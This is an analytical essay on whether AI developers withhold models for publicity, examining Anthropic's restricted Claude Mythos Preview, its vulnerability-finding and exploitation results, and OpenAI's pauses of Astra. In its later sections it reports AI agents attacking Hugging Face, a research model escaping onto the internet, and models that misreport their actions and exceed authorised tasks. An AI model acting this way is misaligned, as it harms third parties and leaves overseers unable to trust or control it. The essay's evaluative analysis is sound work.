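Some observers suspected that Anthropic wanted to reserve its best model for rich customers. AIChief, summarising a TechCrunch report, suggested that the focus on large enterprises had motives beyond cybersecurity. The partners do include some of the world's biggest companies, and the price of $125 per million tokens is two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 two months later.

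Under this theory, Anthropic would keep the model exclusive and the price high. Instead, in June it began selling nearly the same abilities to anyone at less than half the price. It also charged Glasswing partners no more for Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, than it charged the public for Fable 5. A company using scarcity to raise prices would have charged extra for the model that most people could not get. Prices have since fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the Mythos line is still available only to customers Anthropic has approved.

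A milder version of the theory is still plausible. Free credits are a common way to win customers, and they cost the seller less than their face value if the normal price includes a profit. A bank or chipmaker that has spent two months building Mythos into its security work is likely to go on paying for it. In its 2 June post, Anthropic also mentioned Claude Security, a product that scans code with the company's public models and suggests fixes. Glasswing was probably good for business in this way, but any honest programme that gave important companies a useful tool would be too.

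### Protection against copying

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Restricting access makes this much harder, because the developer knows who its few customers are and can watch how they use the model.

If Anthropic was afraid of distillation, it should have added some protection against it before selling the model widely, and it did. One of Fable 5's classifiers looks for distillation and hands suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had already detected large-scale attempts to copy Claude in authoritarian countries, and that a copied model might reach the public without safeguards. (Fable 5 also limited help with AI research, which some developers took as a further move against competitors.)

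Anthropic did not mention distillation in its April announcement, so if fear of copying influenced the decision, it left out one of its reasons. Its choice of partners suggests that it feared only some competitors, if any. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all develop AI models, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to all three on the first day. However, it could hold them to a contract, which it could not do with an anonymous customer abroad.

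If a competitor can distil Mythos and give the result away, Anthropic loses its commercial advantage and attackers get a hacking tool. The classifier is good evidence that Anthropic cared about distillation by June, but it cannot show whether the commercial or the safety risk mattered more to the company.

### Too few chips

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Mythos was huge and expensive to run, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. According to this theory, Anthropic's later large deals for computing power allowed it to release Fable 5. The article presents this as one of several theories in circulation and is a weak source for it.

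Anthropic's own terms for Fable 5 are better evidence. In June it warned that demand for the model would be very high and hard to predict. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had "sufficient capacity" to restore it to their plans. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and only for a week. If Anthropic had to ration Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens, it would probably have had even more trouble supplying Mythos Preview at $125 in April, assuming that prices roughly follow costs.

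The lower price in June also fits the theory. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the company had apparently found a way to offer the same abilities more cheaply. It never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and may have been waiting for a version it could afford to run for millions of people.

A shortage of chips does not fully explain the restriction, however. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview on its API to anyone for $125 and left it out of the subscriptions. That is close to what it did with Fable 5, which API customers could use fully from the first day. It could also have limited how much each customer used. Instead it turned paying customers away and promised $100 million worth of computing to organisations that maintain important software, which then ran the model "at large scale".

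The June release does not show how much the chips mattered, because Anthropic added new safeguards at the same time as it lowered the price and widened access. Outsiders cannot work out the running costs either. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count and architecture among the details Anthropic has not disclosed. Most plausibly, a chip shortage limited how widely Anthropic could have offered Mythos in April, so it gave up less by withholding the model than it appeared to. If so, Anthropic should have said so. It was open about capacity in June, when it had a product to ration, but its April announcement gave danger as the only reason.

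### Time to repair the flaws

The case for the delay depends on there being a fix to wait for, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had complained in 2019 was missing with GPT-2. Once an operating system's maker has repaired a flaw and people have installed the update, an attacker gains nothing by finding it. Each week that defenders have the better tool can therefore do lasting good, even if attackers get the same tool later.

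Anthropic expected the advantage to be short. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. It could point to some results, since the makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the flaws it cited as examples in April. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay by the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the "cautious roll-out was justified". It describes trying Fable 5 and finding that it made competing models feel "small and dumb". It also warns that people can bypass the guardrails on a public model, which is a reason to fix as many flaws as possible before release.

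How much the two months helped is less clear. By Anthropic's account, finding flaws was no longer the difficult part. Its partners had found over 10,000 serious ones, but people still had to check them, report them to the software's maintainers and write the fixes. The 2 June post has no figure for how many they had finished. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a long list of flaws is of little use to someone with no time to fix them. If most of the flaws were still unfixed on 9 June, Anthropic was relying mainly on Fable 5's classifiers to protect the public.

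Mtslive reports that, to Anthropic's surprise, a group other than the companies it had chosen also had access to Mythos Preview. Unauthorised access is embarrassing for a company that had just warned the world about the model, and it weakens the claim that only trusted defenders were using it. But it is poor evidence that the warning was insincere, because companies that truly fear break-ins suffer them too. If the intruders used the model without copying its weights, Anthropic could still cut off their access.

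## Could Claude Mythos Preview do what Anthropic claimed?

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and exploit them, that is, write code that uses a flaw to crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. These are separate skills. Someone may find hundreds of flaws without being able to break into anything, because an attacker can't reach many of them and other defences often get in the way. The sceptics mostly tested how well AI models find flaws, while the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claims is about exploiting them.

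### What Anthropic claimed

In its April announcement, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that it had already found thousands of zero-days. Anthropic's security researchers gave more detail the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to, nearly always without human help after the first instruction. They added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had set it to work overnight and woken up to a complete, working attack.

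Anthropic put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and told Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once on different files, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network, along with several dozen other findings.

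To show that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, the researchers compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Both models tried to write working attacks on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

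Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an outsider could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a successful attack. The Linux attacks that worked required an ordinary account on the machine. The researchers also thought that the flaw in the video software FFmpeg, one of the three examples in the announcement, would be hard to exploit.

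In April, outsiders had to take most of this on trust. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For only a few of them, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its report on the flaw, and promised to release the report within 135 days of telling the software's maker. Anyone could then recompute the code and check that Anthropic had not written the report after publishing the fingerprint.

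The figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. Anthropic estimated that, if the other reports were similar, the model had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. However, the company sent the reports that looked most serious for review, so the 198 may not have been typical.

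### Cheaper models and the FreeBSD flaw

Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws, challenged the announcement within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he revisited one of Anthropic's most striking examples, a 17-year-old flaw that let a stranger take complete control of some machines running the FreeBSD operating system. He gave eight cheaper models the short stretch of code containing the flaw, told them what it was for and which data came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which cost 11 cents per million tokens.

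The result is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds, because Fort gave the models the function that contained the mistake. They only had to recognise it. A model searching by itself must also avoid flagging harmless code, and the core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 source files. If the model wrongly flagged one file in ten, someone would have to check 3,500 false alarms. Fort acknowledged that his figures were an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search. He argued that well-designed software around a model can narrow the search, as Anthropic's own method did by ranking files.

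Chase Brower, a reader, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort considered this a fair test and ran both versions through the models, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time. But three of them, including gpt-oss-20b, also called the repaired code vulnerable every time, and only the larger gpt-oss-120b was right in every run. The three had described the real mistake correctly, so they were not just guessing, but nobody could have used their verdicts to tell the original code from the repaired code.

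The cheap models did worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which takes more reasoning to see. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, declared the faulty OpenBSD code secure.

Fort ran a second experiment to answer the objection about searching. He built a simple scanner that gives each file in a codebase separately to a cheap model. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times to weed out mistakes. *System Over Model* reports that he first tried six models on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, with three runs each. They found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Even gpt-oss-20b, which had failed on the repaired function every time, did not make that mistake. The extra checking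 seems to have made up for some of the models' weaknesses.

Fort then ran GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, over the entire core of FreeBSD for ten hours. The scanner produced hundreds of candidates, and Fort examined the 30 or 40 with the highest scores, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared the fix, and the project's security team was investigating another, a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years. Fort spent less than $100 in total, including a scan of OpenBSD.

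This is better evidence against Anthropic than the eight-out-of-eight result, since the cheap model found real bugs without anyone pointing them out. But a bug is not always a security flaw, and FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious the memory error was. We also don't know whether the scanner would have ranked the famous FreeBSD flaw among the 30 or 40 candidates that Fort thought worth reviewing. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

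Fort did not have the cheap models carry out any attacks. They reasoned well about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none of them came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a practical obstacle. Some suggested other methods, which he did not try. He wrote that this kind of inventive engineering distinguishes models like Mythos, and that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". His complaint was that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive Mythos's abilities were.

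AISLE sells the system around the model and uses models from several companies, so it gains customers if people accept Fort's view that the system matters more than access to Mythos. But Fort published his transcripts and gave away the scanner, so people with no stake in AISLE can repeat his tests.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Anthropic offered him access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He signed a contract but never got access, and eventually someone else ran the model on curl and sent him a report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false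 positives that pointed to shortcomings curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But he thought all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that had not yet used them would probably find a huge number. He also allowed that Mythos Preview might be much better on other software.

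One objection to his verdict is that curl was an unusually hard test. Its developers had checked it for years with automated tools, paid audits and then several AI scanners, so even a better model might have found little. AISLE told SecurityWeek that in curl "the easy bugs are long gone". A fair comparison would require running Mythos Preview and the earlier tools on the same version of the code.

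However, curl had many more flaws than this objection suggests. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 of them, including one he called "rather significant". By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year. Some were known before the Mythos scan, and later code changes may have introduced others. Unless those changes account for most of the later discoveries, the scan missed many flaws that people and other tools later found.

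That may be due more to the scan than to the model. Stenberg called it a first analysis, while Anthropic's researchers got their results from a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The curl report is good evidence that one pass with Mythos Preview did not transform the security of a well-kept project, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws in other software.

### Hundreds of repairs in Firefox

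By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that version 150 of the browser included fixes for 271 security bugs the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. These figures are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own count because a software maker that fixes a flaw has accepted that it exists.

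Mozilla's high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, not that anyone has shown how to attack Firefox with it. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to find out whether a bug can be exploited. It assumes that certain memory errors could be exploited with enough effort, and says that an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. Its records also showed AI models repeatedly trying and failing to escape through a route that Mozilla had closed some years earlier.

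It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, less than a twelfth as many. But in the meantime, after receiving the first bugs from Anthropic in February, Mozilla had built its own system for running many copies of a model in parallel, testing suspected bugs on the real program and discarding duplicates. Mozilla credits both this system and the better models, and says that a new model improved every stage of the work. It had already found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6.

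The industry's figures have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had free credits at the time, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. To separate the effect of the model from that of the spending, researchers would need to test different models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no such benchmark for finding flaws where the best models were not already scoring close to the maximum.

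Epoch AI therefore judged Mythos Preview very capable at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but was unsure how much better it was than its predecessors. This seems right. The curl and AISLE results count against a sudden leap in finding flaws, but Mythos Preview still led to 271 repairs in a browser that outside researchers and Mozilla's staff had been testing for years.

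### How often were the reports wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had complained that Anthropic published no false-positive rate. The 89 per cent figure measures how often the contractors agreed about a flaw's severity, not how often a reported flaw turned out not to be real. Mozilla counted the 271 bugs it repaired but did not publish how many reports it rejected, so its count does not provide a false-positive rate either.

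The answer depends on the type of flaw. When a program misuses its memory, researchers can run it with a tool that detects the error as it happens, so they can easily discard false reports. Carlini and colleagues said that Mozilla had confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 reported, and that they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. No such tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not check those reports nearly as well. The scan of curl found no memory vulnerabilities, so its five claims were of the kind that is harder to check automatically, which may be why three were wrong.

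Stenberg got a larger sample in November 2026, after curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's scanner had rated one medium and the rest low. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all at low severity. They judged that 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

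Of the 45 claims, 40 (89 per cent) were false in the sense that curl did not consider them vulnerabilities, but only 4 (9 per cent) identified nothing that needed fixing. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Eighty per cent turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 per cent of other reports that year. Curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the number confirmed. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model the scanner uses, so Stenberg's figures can't be used to judge Mythos.

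Reports like these still take up volunteers' time. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs remained unfixed, most of the fixes had needed human work, and he was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

Some users had a better impression. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access to Mythos Preview, reported few false positives. Stenberg had also found barely any among the 20 or so ordinary bugs in the May report. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. If so, the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it reduces human checking.

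### Tests of breaking in

In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. Anthropic had already stressed this difference in its technical post of 7 April, which compared two successful Firefox attacks with 181. The earlier post makes it less likely that Anthropic changed its emphasis because Fort and Stenberg had questioned the model's skill at finding flaws. But the announcement gave more prominence to the thousands of flaws, so critics had good reason to test that part.

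The best outside evidence on whether Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave the model a set of puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

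AISI also built a simulated company network and tested whether models could take it over, a 32-step task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $12,500 at the price Anthropic had set for its partners. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

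AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten. No other model had completed the industrial simulation.

AISI's tests were easier than most real attacks. The model started with access to the network, no security staff were trying to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's warning of severe consequences for economies and national security. Still, the tests by AISI, which had no model to sell, support the claim that Mythos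 Preview could carry out a long attack by itself.

Other tests gave similar results. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. AI companies had supplied some of the scores, but the index also included AISI's results. On this evidence, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws.

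### A public model that did nearly as well

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced it was withholding Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's first results. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, and took over the simulated company network in two of ten attempts. AISI's May post put this at three of ten, matching Mythos Preview's initial result.

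In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) took AISI's results to mean that the two models were comparable, and noted that anyone could use OpenAI's. His headline is about finding vulnerabilities, but AISI's tests mostly require a model to exploit them as well. The tests do not measure how well a model can search millions of lines of code for unknown flaws, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview had done.

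Epoch AI thinks the two models looked equal partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. It says Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version, which later took over the network in six of ten attempts. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference, and on newer, harder ones Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The network results alone can't settle the question, because two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of success would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

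Even if GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker, its release undermines the idea that only Anthropic had a model that could do this. But it doesn't weaken the claim that such a model is dangerous, because a second company's model taking over the same network makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke or misleadingly presented. Anthropic had also expected such abilities to spread, and forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have them within six to twelve months. By then, AISI had already found that one was close.

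GPT-5.5 matters more for the value of the delay, which was meant to give defenders a head start. If attackers could get most of the same help from GPT-5.5 within weeks, the delay gave defenders less time than Anthropic had hoped. How much less depends on OpenAI's safeguards. AISI's success rates measure what GPT-5.5 could do, but criminals may not get the same help, because a model that takes over a test network for a government institute may still refuse to help an anonymous customer do the same.

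According to Epoch AI, some sceptics also pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. This is a fair argument against anyone who expected immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that models of this strength are safe to release. Victims often discover break-ins late or keep them quiet, and they may never learn whether the attacker used AI. Epoch AI considered the argument in June and still concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models were not just hype. It wrote that if everyone had them, software makers would need to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

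## Do companies hold models back when it costs them or when nobody is told?

A company that withheld models for publicity would want people to know about it and would try to give up little by doing so. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed to, because it was short of chips. Decisions that a company kept private, or that meant giving up something it plainly wanted, are a better test of whether companies withhold models for publicity.

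### The Claude that Anthropic did not launch in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI, and that it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A 2024 Time magazine profile also attributed the decision to fear of setting off a race.

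Part of this has independent support. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant with up to 52 billion parameters, so the company had something like Claude by then. But the only evidence for its reason for not selling the model is its own statement, made about a week before it began selling Claude.

The model may not have been ready. Anthropic was about a year old and had few people to build a product or support customers. Nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", and analysts at the bank UBS later estimated that it had reached 100 million users in two months. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in an enormous market, but in the summer of 2022 that would have looked like a much smaller sacrifice. It knew how strong the demand was only from December, when it was already preparing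 to sell Claude.

Publicity is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, since a company gets no attention for restraint that nobody hears about. Anthropic has benefited from telling the story afterwards, because it markets itself partly on caution. It also gave a different reason than it did for Mythos. It said it was worried about how competitors would react, and did not claim that people would do serious harm with the first Claude.

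### Google's long refusal to release LaMDA

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021, but did not let the public use it. In August 2022 it began letting small numbers of people try a few narrow demonstrations in an app. Google got some publicity from showing LaMDA, but it did not advertise the model as too dangerous to release.

Reporters and former employees supplied most of what outsiders know about the refusal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let people outside the company try it. Executives turned them down more than once, in at least one case because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. That gave them some interest in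 making Google look timid, but evidence of restraint is still more convincing when it comes from people who objected to it.

Google's leaders also gave a more self-interested reason. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. People expect Google to give correct answers, but LaMDA often made answers up. The fear proved justified in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot Google had built on LaMDA, contained a mistake about a space telescope and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. A chatbot that answers questions directly also leaves less room for the search advertisements that provide most of Google's income.

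Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tested Bard had called it a liar, and that a senior manager had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. This suggests that competition, rather than an improvement in the model, changed Google's mind. However, ChatGPT also weakened the safety case for waiting, because withholding one chatbot does little to protect people who can use another.

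Because of the delay, Google lost its lead in a technology its own researchers had largely invented, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. LaMDA is good evidence that a company will withhold a model for years without using its dangers to promote it. It is weaker evidence that Google was concerned for the public, because fear of embarrassment would have led it to do much the same.

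Nobody can say how common such cases are. Outsiders learn about quiet restraint only if somebody later decides to talk about it.

### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

Less than four months after Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, OpenAI issued a similar warning about its own next model, Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it was pausing some work on Astra because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. OpenAI's decisions that summer and autumn followed several security incidents. The main ones were an attack by its own agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July and a research model's brief escape onto the internet in September.

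Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July attack, OpenAI paused work in which its strongest models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

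Altman announced the pause on X, writing that "model progress is now extremely rapid" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026). That is a warning to the public, but it is also good news for investors. OpenAI had other reasons to want to look responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown.

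But OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if nobody had been watching. A company whose software has just broken into another company's systems may face lawsuits and lose customers if it happens again. This motive is self-interested, but it has little to do with hype and depends on the danger being real.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, the top level in its rules for judging dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. Fried (2026) reported for Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that the company planned to release Astra widely but let only a limited group of testers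 use its strongest hacking abilities.

Astra went on sale to its first customers two days later, on Thursday. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity, among other fields, and reported a score of 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench. OpenAI was now promoting the model with an ability it had described as a grave danger on Tuesday, although ordinary customers could not use that ability in full. Anyone who found the Mythos announcement too much like advertising has the same reason to object to this one.

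The press was also unfair to OpenAI. In its headline for Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, TechRadar claimed that the company had released the model anyway "because it took 'years of research and big bets'". OpenAI used those words to describe how it had made Astra, not to explain why it was releasing the model.

OpenAI's arrangement closely resembles Anthropic's in June, when Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Altman had ridiculed restricted access, and the fact that he adopted much of it within months makes it harder to dismiss as a gimmick. This does not prove that he was wrong about Anthropic's motives, and a cynic could say that he copied a sales technique that worked.

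### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

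This would be a strange way to advertise a model. OpenAI was admitting to a defect, and no business wants software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Anthropic's warning about Mythos, by contrast, described a skill that security departments would pay for. OpenAI also made its announcement a day before its annual developer conference, as Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and companies normally use such events to show off new products.

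The defect suggests another explanation, that GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor product. OpenAI had intended to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, to do complicated jobs with less human help. Users most need honest reports on jobs like these. The safety and commercial reasons for withholding the model were therefore almost the same, much as they were for LaMDA.

But OpenAI seems to have become stricter. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had therefore sold a model with a serious fault, probably without having measured it, and a few months later it held back another model for a similar fault.

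### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. It has not given a figure for the costs, but the reported dates give some idea of how long the delays were.

OpenAI halted some work on Astra on 7 August and began releasing the model on 3 September, so that halt cannot have delayed the launch by more than 27 days. Other work had stopped at the time of the July attack, and counting from then raises the limit to about seven weeks. The delay was probably shorter, because some work continued and OpenAI would have needed time to finish the model anyway.

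The largest training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI. Astra came out six days later, which makes it hard to believe the agency report in The Straits Times that this run was going to produce Astra. The delay more likely affected a later model.

The September pause was also short. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It dates the incident that led to the pause to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India had earlier given 20 September. If the Press Trust's date is right, the pause lasted no more than eleven days.

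A company that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments, so the reserved computing power is not all wasted. The new monitoring, however, is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that it adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The estimate covers only the monitored activity, although some reports made it sound like a 20 per cent increase in computing power overall.

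Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more in lost sales. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved model. If the new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5 per cent, which is a guess, the delay cost between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. Even if the increase would have been 15 per cent, the loss would be below 2 per cent.

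OpenAI also had other models to sell in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company had added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. It apparently sold a GPT-6.1 version of Sol as well, since The Geek compares the price of the new Sol with that of GPT-6.1. These sums leave out any ground that OpenAI lost to competitors, which could matter more than a few weeks' sales. On the reported facts, though, OpenAI lost weeks and a modest share of its income by holding back. That is more than a publicity stunt would need to lose, but it is a small loss for a company that believed its models were getting out of control.

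### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both Astra and the new Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the company's first public model to rate High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

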